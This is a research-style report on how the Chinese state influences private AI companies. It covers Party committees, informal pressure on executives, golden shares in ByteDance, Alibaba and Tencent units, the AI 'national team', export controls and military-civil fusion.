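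Estimates of how many private firms have these organisations vary widely. The Party reported that 1.88 million private firms, 73% of the total, had one at the end of 2017. China had about 27 million registered private firms at the time, so the Party must have left most of them out, presumably because many had too few Party members. Neil Thomas, then at the think tank MacroPolo, used a long-running survey of private businesses and reported a rise from 27% in 2002 to 48% in 2018. The share was above 90% among the 500 largest private companies, so the overall average hardly matters for the companies in the AI debate.

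There is less research on what the committees do. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), Curtis Milhaupt and Li-Wen Lin examined the charters of listed companies after the Party told state-owned enterprises to write its role into theirs. About 90% of state-owned companies did so, compared with only about 6% of private ones, which had not been told to. The private companies that volunteered tended to have political connections. Dong, Luo and Wei (2016) found that private firms with a Party organisation did more to provide their workers with social insurance. Neither study examined whether a committee had changed a company's research, and a charter would not record informal pressure from the Party secretary.

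A company's Party secretary may have divided loyalties. Zhou Daiqi, Huawei's Party secretary for many years, was also its chief ethics and compliance officer. A manager whose career depends on the company can explain its interests to officials as well as pass on their wishes. A Party committee seems poorly suited to running an AI laboratory, but it gives officials a known contact for specific requests and may help them hear about problems early.

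### Pressure outside the courts

Officials can do far more damage to a company than the fines in the Cybersecurity Law suggest. Internet companies need licences and a place in the app stores, and regulators can take away both. In April 2018 they suspended downloads of ByteDance's news app and permanently closed its popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. Zhang Yiming, the founder, responded with a public apology, promising to strengthen Party work in the company and to increase its staff of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

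Executives also have reason to fear for themselves. In the U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke*, Clarke recalled that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had disappeared for several months after criticising financial regulation. He thought corporate executives vanished fairly often, and that this did not seem justified even under China's own law. In February 2023 the bank China Renaissance announced that it could not reach its founder, Bao Fan, who had brokered some of the biggest mergers in Chinese technology. The bank later said he was cooperating with an investigation. Officials can also use exit bans to stop people from leaving the country, sometimes because of a business dispute.

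Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that, regardless of the law, a company that refuses the state will face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister". Executives who believe this will often act before they receive an order. In 2026, for example, ByteDance and Alibaba disabled custom AI agents ahead of new rules on human-like AI, according to China Law & Practice's *Dispute Resolution*. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is anticipating the state's wishes in this way or simply complying with regulations.

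### Who complied and who stalled

One of the best-documented cases of compliance predates all these laws. In 2004 the Beijing State Security Bureau asked Yahoo's business in China for information about an email account. Yahoo provided it, and in 2005 a court sentenced the account's owner, the journalist Shi Tao, to 10 years in prison.

In a later case, Zoom gave way under commercial pressure. China blocked the video-calling service in September 2019. According to a US Justice Department complaint published in December 2020, Zoom then agreed to monitor meetings for illegal content as part of a plan to satisfy the authorities. Xinjiang Jin, an employee in China, was Zoom's contact with the police and intelligence services. Prosecutors accused him of passing on users' information and helping to shut down meetings commemorating the Tiananmen Square massacre, including some hosted by people in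 the United States.

The details of the Yahoo and Zoom cases are public largely because both companies are American. Congress questioned Yahoo, and federal prosecutors investigated Zoom. Chinese companies face no such scrutiny at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all helped the authorities pursue suspects, and that Alibaba had a police outpost on its campus for reporting suspected crimes. But no outsider has a reliable count of the requests these companies receive, or of how often they contest them. Yang wrote in March 2019 that there was no public example of a company refusing such a request, other than by leaving the country. The lack of public examples is consistent with total obedience, but also with a good deal of private bargaining.

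In September 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent would not hand over their customers' loan data. The data was meant for Baihang Credit, a credit-scoring company that the central bank had licensed the year before, though the headline presented this as a refusal of Beijing. Baihang's largest shareholder was a state-backed industry association, and affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent each owned 8%. Baihang wanted to combine the lending records of many companies so that lenders could see a borrower's total debts. Handing over the data would have given rivals some of Alibaba's and Tencent's most valuable information.

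Alibaba and Tencent did resist Baihang for about two years, but Baihang was a weak body with no power of arrest, so their refusal is little evidence of how either company would have treated the Ministry of State Security. Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, gave way once stronger regulators took over. In September 2021, after the authorities had stopped Ant's stock market listing, its consumer credit service began sending data to the central bank's own credit database.

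Huawei may have resisted more quietly. Eva Dou, who wrote a history of the company, told The Diplomat in January 2025 that it had tried not to become too intertwined with Beijing because its founder feared it would lose its competitive edge inside the state bureaucracy. She added that technology companies everywhere have to meet their governments' national security requirements. A reader quoted the interview in the comments below *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025). Dou describes a general attitude, not a specific demand that Huawei refused, but her account fits a company that would hand over data and still fight to keep officials out of its management.

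### Staff, start-ups and exports since 2025

Since 2025 Beijing has used its powers more openly to keep AI people and technology in China. The Wall Street Journal reported around the start of March 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, but had not formally banned such trips. The officials worried that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might have an executive detained, as Canada had detained Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in 2018. The Information reported the same month that the parent company of the AI start-up DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.

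Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders, tested how far these powers reach abroad. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for more than 2 billion US dollars. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would review the sale under its rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the economic planning commission prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

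Clarke had already raised the legal question in his interview, when he discussed whether ByteDance could sell TikTok. ByteDance is a Cayman Islands company, and he did not see what gave China jurisdiction over the sale of its foreign subsidiary. He observed that operating in China exposed the company to government pressure, which is different from legal jurisdiction. China had found one legal basis for intervening in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to its list of restricted exports. Officials could pressure Manus more simply, because two of its founders were in China.

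Beijing has since been turning such interventions into general rules. A State Council regulation that China Law & Practice covered in July 2026 widened official oversight of Chinese companies' overseas investments. Lawyers from Zhong Lun, a firm that had advised Huawei, explained the regulation. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. China Law & Practice counted 40 technologies facing bans or restrictions, including chips.

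The draft on AI is narrower than those numbers suggest. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but would not stop foreigners from using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models openly, so they would keep a good deal of freedom. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

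In all these cases, officials stopped a person, a company or a piece of technology from leaving. This is strong evidence that they have the power to forbid, and the Manus case suggests that moving to Singapore is not enough to escape it. An engineer who cannot emigrate is more likely to keep working for a Chinese company, which affects a race with the United States, but the company still decides what the engineer works on.

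### Ford's contrast with American firms

Ford said that an American company would go to court where a Chinese one could only say yes. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did go to court in 2026. It had sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The company asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full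 appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Ford's contrast still holds, because Anthropic refused in public, sued its own government and won one of two rulings, and no Chinese AI company is known to have tried anything similar. But he did not mention that the US government can punish a company for insisting on conditions, as it did Anthropic, and that a court may let the penalty stand.

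## What control do special management shares give the state?

A special management share, which journalists often call a golden share, is a small state stake in a private company, usually about 1%, that carries rights an ordinary 1% shareholder would not have. By the end of 2023, Chinese state bodies had bought such stakes in units of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter. Some American politicians and analysts took the purchases as evidence that Beijing controlled the companies. The rights, which were extensive at ByteDance, mostly concerned what people in China could read and watch. There is little evidence that officials used them to direct AI research.

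### From state media to private apps

Governments have often used golden shares to keep a veto over companies they once owned. China's leaders at first planned to use special management shares in a similar way, according to the Wall Street Journal article *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies* (Wei, 2023). Xi's 2013 reform agenda included the shares as a way to reduce the state's role in the economy. The state would sell its majority holdings in media and other firms to private investors while keeping some control.

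Officials then applied the idea to companies the state had never owned. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups buying these shares to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times in January 2023. Wei reported that from the same year officials discussed taking stakes in online media companies in return for licences to expand. By October 2017 the government was pushing for shares in some of the largest technology companies, including Tencent, according to a Forbes article reposted in Climateer Investing's *Control* (2017).

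The rules for online news that took effect in June 2017 mention special management shares in a single sentence. DigiChina's translation, *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), requires a licence for anyone who provides news through apps, microblogs, messaging tools or live streams, and counts comment on politics, the economy, military matters and foreign affairs as news. Article 6 subjects providers "meeting conditions" to a special management share system and leaves the details to the Cyberspace Administration. It does not specify the conditions, the size of the stake or the rights that come with it. *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief from Sayari, a firm that sells corporate data, describes this as an order to all online news providers, although the text covers only those that meet the conditions.

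The regulator's bargaining power came from the licences, which last three years. A company could in theory refuse to sell it a share, but the regulator also decided whether the company's news app could stay open. ByteDance told the Wall Street Journal that its main Chinese subsidiary had to accept a special management share to obtain licences for its apps. Reuters' sources made a weaker claim in Inquirer Business' *China acquires ‘golden shares’ in two Alibaba units* (2023), that the shares can help firms when they apply to distribute news and video.

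### How a purchase works

Weibo has to describe its arrangement to investors because its shares trade in New York. In April 2020 the company WangTouTongDa paid 10.7 million yuan for 1% of Beijing Weimeng Technology, Weibo's main operating company in China. Yang and Goh reported for Reuters in 2021 that WangTouTongDa belongs to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the Cyberspace Administration and the finance ministry set up. The regulator therefore acts through the fund and a company that exists to hold the shares.

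Weimeng holds Weibo's licence to provide internet content. Four employees of Weibo or its parent, Sina, own 99% of Weimeng, under contracts that give their votes to a Weibo subsidiary and allow it to buy them out. The state's company owns the other 1% and signed none of these contracts, so Weibo cannot vote that stake or force its sale. According to Weibo's annual report for 2025, the state's company can appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and veto certain content decisions and some future financing. Weibo says it still has effective control of Weimeng.

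The 1% stake also carries a normal share of Weimeng's profits, but much of the money goes to fees before profit is calculated. In 2025, Weimeng and the other Chinese companies that Weibo controls by contract took in about 1.5 billion US dollars from outside customers and paid Weibo's subsidiaries 706 million dollars for technical services, sales and trademarks.

### ByteDance

On 30 April 2021 a similar company, WangTouZhongWen, bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, which held licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. WangTouZhongWen's three owners were the China Internet Investment Fund, the state broadcaster China Media Group and the investment arm of the Beijing city government, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021).

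The state paid 2 million yuan, or about 309,000 dollars, for its 1% stake in the ByteDance unit. KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* reported that the unit raised its registered capital, the sum its owners commit to put in, from 10 million to 200 million yuan as part of the deal. The state paid exactly 1% of the new figure, with no premium for Douyin's success. That price valued the whole unit at about 31 million dollars, while investors had valued the ByteDance group at roughly 180 billion dollars a few months earlier. A 1% stake in the group would have cost 1.8 billion dollars, nearly 6,000 times what the state paid. The two valuations are not strictly comparable, because the unit was only one part of the group and its profits flowed offshore. But the gap is so large that the state must have been buying a seat on the board rather than making an ordinary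 investment.

That seat went to Wu Shugang, who had run the Cyberspace Administration's division for supervising online commentary. The Financial Times saw the company's charter and bylaws, which are the best evidence of the powers any of these shares carry. Wu had a say in the unit's business strategy, investment plans, mergers and use of profits, and a vote on its top three executives and their pay. The other two directors could outvote him on some of these matters, but he could block the appointment or dismissal of the unit's editor-in-chief, in effect its chief censor. He could also chair its content safety committee or choose its chair.

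The Hong Kong lawyer Paul Haswell told Yang and Goh that such stakes were turning technology companies into something like state-owned enterprises. That fairly describes how ByteDance's Chinese apps chose an editor, but it fits the rest of the business less well, because Wu had one vote in three and the unit was only part of the group.

The purchase gave the state no shares in TikTok or in ByteDance's parent company in the Cayman Islands, which American politicians often missed. At the congressional hearing on TikTok in March 2023, Representative Dan Crenshaw argued that the Chinese Communist Party controlled TikTok because the government held golden shares in its parent, as The Wire China (2023) reported. Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive, denied that the Party was in control. In 2021, another TikTok executive had exaggerated in the other direction by telling Congress that TikTok had "no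 affiliation" with the Beijing unit, although both belonged to ByteDance. CNN's Laura He recalled the remark in *China still wants to control Big Tech. It’s just pulling different strings*.

Crenshaw could have made a better argument from Wei's reporting. People involved in the policy discussions told Wei that the purchase was partly meant to give the government a say in what happened to TikTok's recommendation algorithm, after Donald Trump tried to force a sale of the app's American business. By March 2023 the state's director came from the Cyberspace Administration's bureau for data security and algorithm governance. ByteDance maintained that the subsidiary had no input into TikTok.

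Ye reported for Reuters in October 2023 that ByteDance had agreed to the stake in late 2019, a year and a half before it appeared in the company register. That date complicates this account, because Trump did not order the sale until August 2020. Perhaps officials found a second use for a purchase they had already arranged. The export restrictions of 2020 gave them another way to block a transfer of the algorithm. The agreement also came before the crackdown on internet companies, although many reports in 2021 treated the stake as part of it. The Information, which broke the story, described the stake at the time as part of a longer effort to supervise social media and news.

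### Alibaba and Tencent

| Group | Date of purchase | State buyer | Company that sold 1% | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | April 2020 | China Internet Investment Fund | Beijing Weimeng Technology | Social media |
| ByteDance | April 2021 | The same fund and two other state bodies | Beijing ByteDance Technology | Short video and news |
| Alibaba | September 2022 | Zhejiang Media Group | Youku Film and Television | Streaming video |
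| Alibaba | December 2022 or January 2023 | China Internet Investment Fund | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | Streaming video and a web browser |
| Tencent | October 2023 | China Internet Investment Fund | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | IT and internet services |

The case of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba unit, appears to fit the idea that the shares are about media, even though Reuters gave the unit's main focus as "research and experimentation". Its holdings included the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb, and two people involved told the Financial Times that the regulator wanted tighter control over content on both. The unit's new director had the same name as a mid-level official at the Cyberspace Administration.

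The stake in Youku's film and television unit went to a state media group from Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province. In January 2023 a person close to Tencent told the Financial Times that the company also wanted a local shareholder, a government body from its home city of Shenzhen, instead of the Beijing fund. The video site Bilibili was asking for a buyer from Shanghai. The companies presumably expected an easier relationship with officials whose city benefited from their success. But in October the Beijing fund bought the Tencent stake for 600,000 yuan, about 82,000 dollars, through another of its holding companies, Ye reported. Tencent declined to comment, and the stake in Tencent has no publicly stated aim as specific as the one for Alibaba. A person close to the company had told Wei that the investment would not affect its global business.

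The rights also seem to vary from deal to deal. In 2022 Beijing's city broadcaster took 1% of the main Chinese company of Kuaishou, Douyin's largest rival, but Kuaishou said the broadcaster had no veto over its business. A 1% state holding in a corporate register is therefore a reason to check whether the company's charter resembles ByteDance's, though the official's rights could be much weaker than at ByteDance.

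### Do the rights reach AI development?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued that ownership is weak evidence of control, citing Weibo's 1% share as one example. It drew on Li-Wen Lin and Curtis Milhaupt, who call the state's special rights as a shareholder "super-control rights". For example, a state shareholder of any size may propose directors, whereas a private one needs at least 3% of the shares. The state can also effectively veto asset transfers that could affect its interests.

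Ordinary state investments also carry these rights, which include proposing a director and vetoing the sale of an asset. The other shareholders may reject the nominee, and the veto only lets the state block a sale. None of these rights would let an official tell a research team what to build.

ByteDance's charter comes closest to giving the state control over AI work. The state's director has a say over strategy and investment in the ByteDance unit where the state holds a stake. The director could object if the unit planned to buy computing power or train a model, and would at least learn of the plan early. Ivan Platonov, a technology analyst in Beijing, told KrASIA that new technology companies were in many respects a "black box" to the state, and he saw the ByteDance stake as a way to gain some supervision from inside. A board seat suits that purpose, but a single director would need other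 directors' votes to start a research project.

Content and AI overlap, however. ByteDance was best known for its recommendation algorithms, which are AI, and an official who decides what Douyin may show has some influence over how engineers tune its algorithm. The same would be true of a chatbot if the unit ran one, since its answers are content too. The state has also taken golden shares outside media. Reuters counted Full Truck Alliance, an Uber-like service for lorries, among the companies with such shares, and explained that the government had begun to extend them to firms with large stores of data. Sayari nonetheless judged in 2024 that the main targets so far were media and content companies.

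It is harder to tell what the shares changed in practice. Jeffrey Towson, a former professor at Peking University, told KrASIA that 1% of ByteDance "doesn't change much", because the state does not need ownership to control Chinese media. The censors could already close an app or withdraw its licence, so a stricter Douyin after April 2021 would not prove that Wu's seat was the cause. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, thought that the stakes in Sina (Weibo's parent) and ByteDance had given the government a more direct say over content and vetoes over important corporate decisions. She described these rights in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* but did not measure how often officials used them. *Governance by One-Lot Shares*, a finance study, measures the effects of tiny holdings in Chinese listed companies, but the holder is a quasi-official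 investor that protects small shareholders, so the results cannot be applied to a censor with a board seat.

State investors in specialist AI developers mostly held more ordinary stakes. The China Internet Investment Fund invested in SenseTime and another facial-recognition company, CloudWalk. By May 2022 it had invested in more than 40 technology companies, but most of these deals did not appear to involve golden shares, according to *China's golden tech grab*, a commentary in the Oman Observer. The commentary identified board seats at only two companies, ByteDance and Weibo.

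State money has become much more common in the industry since then. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, found the state among the investors in both DeepSeek and Zhipu, two of China's leading model developers. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, by one data provider's count, up from just under 79% in 2021. The money came through national funds, local investment companies, state-owned enterprises and privately managed funds, which may have different aims for a start-up. Neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu is known to have a special management share. The state has bought such shares in subsidiaries of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which all develop large models. Where the purpose is known, it was mainly to supervise content.

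## What did membership of the AI "national team" mean?

Membership gave a company a title, a field of AI to lead and some help in reaching public institutions such as hospitals and courts. In return, the company promised to share part of its technology with other developers, mostly at its own expense. Beijing used membership to steer companies, often toward work they had already begun.

### The fifteen members

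The science ministry announced the first four members in November 2017, at a meeting to launch its AI megaproject, according to *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a bulletin from USITO, an American technology trade group in Beijing. SenseTime joined in 2018. The ministry added ten more companies on 29 August 2019, according to Zhao's (2019) *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform*, in the business publication Caixin.

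"National team" was a nickname. Officially, each company was building a "national open innovation platform", a collection of software, data and other tools that outside developers could use. The table gives each company's field and the share of the company that state bodies owned in December 2024, according to *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025).

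| Joined | Company | Field | State-owned equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Baidu | Self-driving vehicles | 0 |
| 2017 | Alibaba Cloud | Smart cities | 0 |
| 2017 | Tencent | Medical imaging | 0 |
| 2017 | iFlytek | Voice | 13.25% |
| 2018 | SenseTime | Intelligent vision | 0 |
| 2019 | Yitu | Visual computing | 23.72% |
| 2019 | Megvii | Visual perception | 0 |
| 2019 | Hikvision | Video perception | 41.6% |
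| 2019 | Huawei | Basic software and hardware | 0 |
| 2019 | Ping An | Financial inclusion | 13.43% |
| 2019 | JD.com | Supply chains | 0 |
| 2019 | Xiaomi | Home automation | 0 |
| 2019 | Qihoo 360 | Security | 0.56% |
| 2019 | TAL Education | Education | 0 |
| 2019 | Mininglamp | Marketing | 0 |

The average is 6.17%, or less than 4% without Hikvision. The figures cover each group's parent or main company, so they leave out the 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent.

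China Mobile, a state shareholder in iFlytek, has some say in the company's research. It nominates a director who sits on a committee that advises the board on long-term strategy, big investments and research priorities. But China Mobile obtained this position when it bought its stake, years before iFlytek joined the national team, and it promised not to buy more shares without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

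### How a company joined

The ministry published rules for the scheme on 1 August 2019, in its *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction*. Five companies had already joined by then. The ministry named the next ten only four weeks later, so the applicants had probably prepared before the rules came out.

Under these rules, a company chose a narrow field of AI, filled in a form and either nominated itself or obtained a nomination from its provincial science department. A panel of experts then questioned the company about its plan and whether it could carry the plan out, and the ministry made the final choice. Some of the experts came from the advisory group for the AI megaproject. Others ran existing platforms, so Baidu or Tencent could have had a say in who joined them.

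Each member had to do research in its field with universities and other companies, help turn the results into products, offer datasets, models and software to outsiders, and guide smaller companies that wanted to build on them. Under the rules, the company was the main funder of this work, though it could charge for some of its technology.

Members also had to write an annual report, which the provincial science department checked before sending it to the ministry. The ministry could shut a platform if the company stopped carrying out its duties or if the platform had a negative effect on society. The introduction to the English translation says the ministry could shut any platform at any time for any reason, which is a broader power than the text grants.

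A company that lost its platform would have been embarrassed, but would have kept its products, staff and customers. The rules also gave officials no power to appoint a member's researchers or change its technical approach, so they would have needed some other source of leverage to do either.

### What members received

Soon after the scheme expanded, the researcher Benjamin Larsen listed its benefits in DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019). Baidu got places to test self-driving cars, and Tencent got public medical data. Alibaba gained access to city infrastructure, iFlytek to the courts, and SenseTime to surveillance systems. Much of this happened locally. Tencent, for instance, worked with a Shenzhen hospital centre to screen residents for diabetic eye disease, while iFlytek's voice recognition helped to assess oral exams in ten provinces.

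The ministry's rules are vaguer about benefits. In them, the ministry promises "active" support and helpful provincial policies, but it doesn't mention access to government data. The ministry also wanted to coordinate the platforms with AI pilot zones in cities that already had strong universities and technology companies. It planned about 20 of these zones by 2023, according to its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019).

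It is hard to know how much of the access came from the title. Alibaba had launched its City Brain traffic system in Hangzhou in 2016, and iFlytek was working with the Shanghai courts months before the team existed. The data may also have been less useful than it sounds. Cheng and Lim found that contracts and regulations tightly restricted what companies could do with government data, and that AI firms often relied on public data, their own data or computer-generated ("synthetic") data instead. They worked from public documents, so they could have missed informal arrangements that gave companies more leeway.

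Larsen warned that membership could make it harder for companies to expand into rich countries. The US Commerce Department had already put five members, including SenseTime and iFlytek, on its Entity List in October 2019, although it cited their role in surveillance in Xinjiang, not their membership.

### Recruits or applicants?

English-language reports often described the companies as if Beijing had recruited them. *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI 'national team'* (Meng and Dai) called the first four China's "national champions" in AI. Two years later, *China adds Huawei, Hikvision to expanded 'national team' spearheading country's AI efforts* (Dai) said Beijing had "hand-picked" Huawei. Both articles appeared in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba owns. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, still claimed in a submission to the US Commerce Department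 that the Party had "constructed a series of national champions" across the whole AI industry.

Some Chinese reports described the 2019 expansion differently. Yicai Global's *Huawei, Xiaomi and Other Chinese Firms to Give Public Access* described ten companies opening their technology to the public. An article on the news site Huanqiu, *360安全大脑入选国家新一代人工智能开放创新平台* (2019), treated Qihoo 360's selection as proof that the company led its industry. Qihoo 360 presumably wanted customers to see the selection that way.

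The ministry chose the members, so "hand-picked" is fair but incomplete, because by 2019 companies were applying for the title. "Constructed" is much harder to defend, since Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek were all founded around the turn of the century and were leaders in their markets long before the ministry named them.

Larsen thought the platforms "would likely have taken place regardless of central planning", because leading AI companies in other countries were building similar ones. The dates support his view. Google released its machine-learning software, TensorFlow, for free in 2015. Baidu released its own, PaddlePaddle, for free in 2016 and announced its open self-driving platform in April 2017, seven months before it joined the team. Companies have commercial reasons to give such tools away, because developers who learn them may later pay for other services.

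Larsen still thought the scheme mattered because it nudged private companies closer to the government's long-term goals and gave them a part in writing technical standards. But he also noticed that many members competed in one another's fields. The rules called for one platform per field "in principle", yet the ministry gave four companies fields that are hard to tell apart: SenseTime got intelligent vision, Yitu visual computing, Megvii visual perception and Hikvision video perception.

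In November 2018 a second ministry, the industry ministry, began its own search for companies to lead AI projects, and South China Morning Post's *China to boost its ‘national team’* used the same nickname for it. The ministry planned to pick up to three companies in each of 17 areas, including intelligent vehicles and AI chips, and promised them "great support and promotion". If Beijing had been running AI as a single project, it would have had little need for two teams under two ministries, both with places for self-driving cars. The overlap fits Ding's account of agencies competing for control of AI policy.

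### Protection from competitors

Gregory Allen reported in a CNAS paper that SenseTime believed the "national team" title would keep state-owned competitors away. He also quoted Bing Xu, one of the company's founders, who felt "very lucky" to run a private company in such an important field, because governments had historically kept technologies like rockets and nuclear power for themselves.

This protection can't have been worth much. Six months after Allen's paper came out, the ministry added three more companies that worked on images or video to the team. One was Hikvision, whose largest shareholder is a state-owned defence electronics group. Allen did not say that private companies outside the team had to concede anything to its members, and the ministry's rules did not require them to.

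He did describe cooperation with the security services as a condition of membership. But he thought that nearly every major technology firm cooperated anyway, so it is unclear whether Megvii, for example, had to give anything more once it joined.

### Older champions

China's earlier national champions usually belonged to the state. In the 1990s the government selected about 120 large enterprise groups, most of them state-owned, and some economists called those a "national team" as well. In 2008 it founded COMAC to build airliners that could compete with Boeing and Airbus. The state owned COMAC, paid for its work and chose its chairman, so it could decide what COMAC would build.

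The science ministry had none of these powers over Tencent. If Tencent had lost interest in medical imaging, the ministry could have withdrawn the title and looked for another company to do the work. The agreement did not allow it to replace Tencent's managers, and it was not paying most of the bills. Larsen attributed the change to AI advancing fastest outside the state-owned companies, which had traditionally handled sensitive projects. The government therefore had to work with the firms that had the engineers.

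### The industry alliances

The state had a stronger position in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a forum for companies, universities and officials. Institutions led by the economic planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration set it up in October 2017. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, counted 511 companies among its 567 named members, but state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half the vice-chair positions.

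Luong and Arnold inferred that the alliance probably followed the central government's priorities when they differed from the industry's. In one of their examples, the alliance wanted bodies such as itself, rather than private companies, to lead standard-setting for AI chips. At least for chips, that left less room for the privileged role in standards that SenseTime's executives had described.

The alliance also handed out money through competitions. A small company, iDeepWise, won its 2018 contest for medical AI and received a prize of 500,000 yuan, research subsidies of 6 million yuan over three years and an investment of 20 million yuan from a state-backed fund. The total was about 4 million US dollars, which could decide whether a start-up survived. That sum would have been negligible for Tencent, but Tencent might have noticed that a state-backed alliance was helping another company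 in medical AI, the field the ministry had assigned to Tencent.

China had 190 AI industry alliances by 2019, and some local ones had more leverage over companies. In Hangzhou, companies had to take part in a local alliance to qualify for certain research subsidies. An alliance in Guangzhou arranged agreements between private and state-owned members that gave the Party a place in the private companies' governance.

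Even so, members of the national alliance seem to have followed customer demand. Of the alliance's 158 companies that worked only on AI, 29% sold business services such as consulting and marketing tools, which were not among the product priorities in the government's three-year action plan for AI. Only 2% worked on general-purpose AI tools.

### Results

The fifteen fields did not include large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, although iFlytek's work on voice was fairly close. The ministry chose fields that looked promising between 2017 and 2019, when few people anywhere expected language models to become so important.

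The next table compares the fifteen members with the leading Chinese developers of language models. Choosing the leading developers involves some judgement. The 2026 list starts from Kim (2026), a guide to the Chinese industry, but leaves out the start-ups Baichuan and 01.AI because they had largely stopped competing to build the best general-purpose models.

| Year | Among the fifteen | Not among the fifteen | Members |
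|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime | ByteDance, Zhipu, Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot, 01.AI | 6 of 12 |
| 2026 | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, iFlytek | DeepSeek, ByteDance, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun | 4 of 10 |

Kim treats SenseTime mainly as a vision company and discusses Huawei for its chips. Both still make language models, and including them would bring the 2026 figure to 6 of 12, the same as in 2023.

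The ministry's record of six out of twelve is less impressive than it may look, because it had picked companies that were already large or well funded and could later afford to train language models. Most of the start-ups were too young to have joined, since Zhipu was founded in 2019 and the others in 2021 or later. ByteDance was not among the fifteen either, even though it was already one of China's strongest AI companies in 2019 and belonged to the industry alliance.

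The members had mixed results in their assigned fields. Baidu became a leading operator of driverless taxis and was preparing to start services in Britain and Germany in 2026, subject to approval, according to Ticong's *Pentagon Blacklist Hits China AI Giants Alibaba, Baidu, and Unitree*. SenseTime had less success sharing its technology. When Allen visited in 2018, more than two years after the company announced its machine-learning software, Parrots, no computer scientist he met outside SenseTime had heard of it. Biometric Update's *SenseTime among Chinese AI companies allying amid US sanctions* (2025) reports that the company has since shifted its attention to language models. In July 2021, less than two years after TAL Education joined the team, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which had been most of TAL's business.

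The state has since taken a more direct part in some projects. China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) reported that state-owned China Mobile launched a new national open platform for AI in July 2025, under the guidance of the agency that supervises state-owned companies. China Mobile leads the platform, and private companies take part.

People now use the word "champion" even for companies that were never on the team. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's valuation to its reputation as a national champion and the expectation that the state will support it. Before its models became famous, DeepSeek had received only modest official recognition. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* found that its Beijing company was one of thirty main drafters of a plan for data security standards in 2023, and that an affiliate was a certified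 "high-tech enterprise", as were several hundred thousand other Chinese companies.

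## Did military-civil fusion put private AI at the army's disposal?

Military-civil fusion made it easier for the PLA to buy AI from private companies, but there is little public evidence that it let the army take whatever it wanted. The policy aims to remove barriers between China's civilian economy and its military. Hundreds of private firms have sold AI products to the army, mostly under small contracts they had to compete for. The army has also sought to use language models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone can download without asking the developer.

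### A policy older than Xi

In 1978, Deng Xiaoping called for "civil-military integration", which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. His priority was to rebuild an economy that Mao had left in ruins, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. Later leaders also wanted civilian technology to reach the army. Hu Jintao introduced the phrase "military-civil fusion" in 2007, according to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*.

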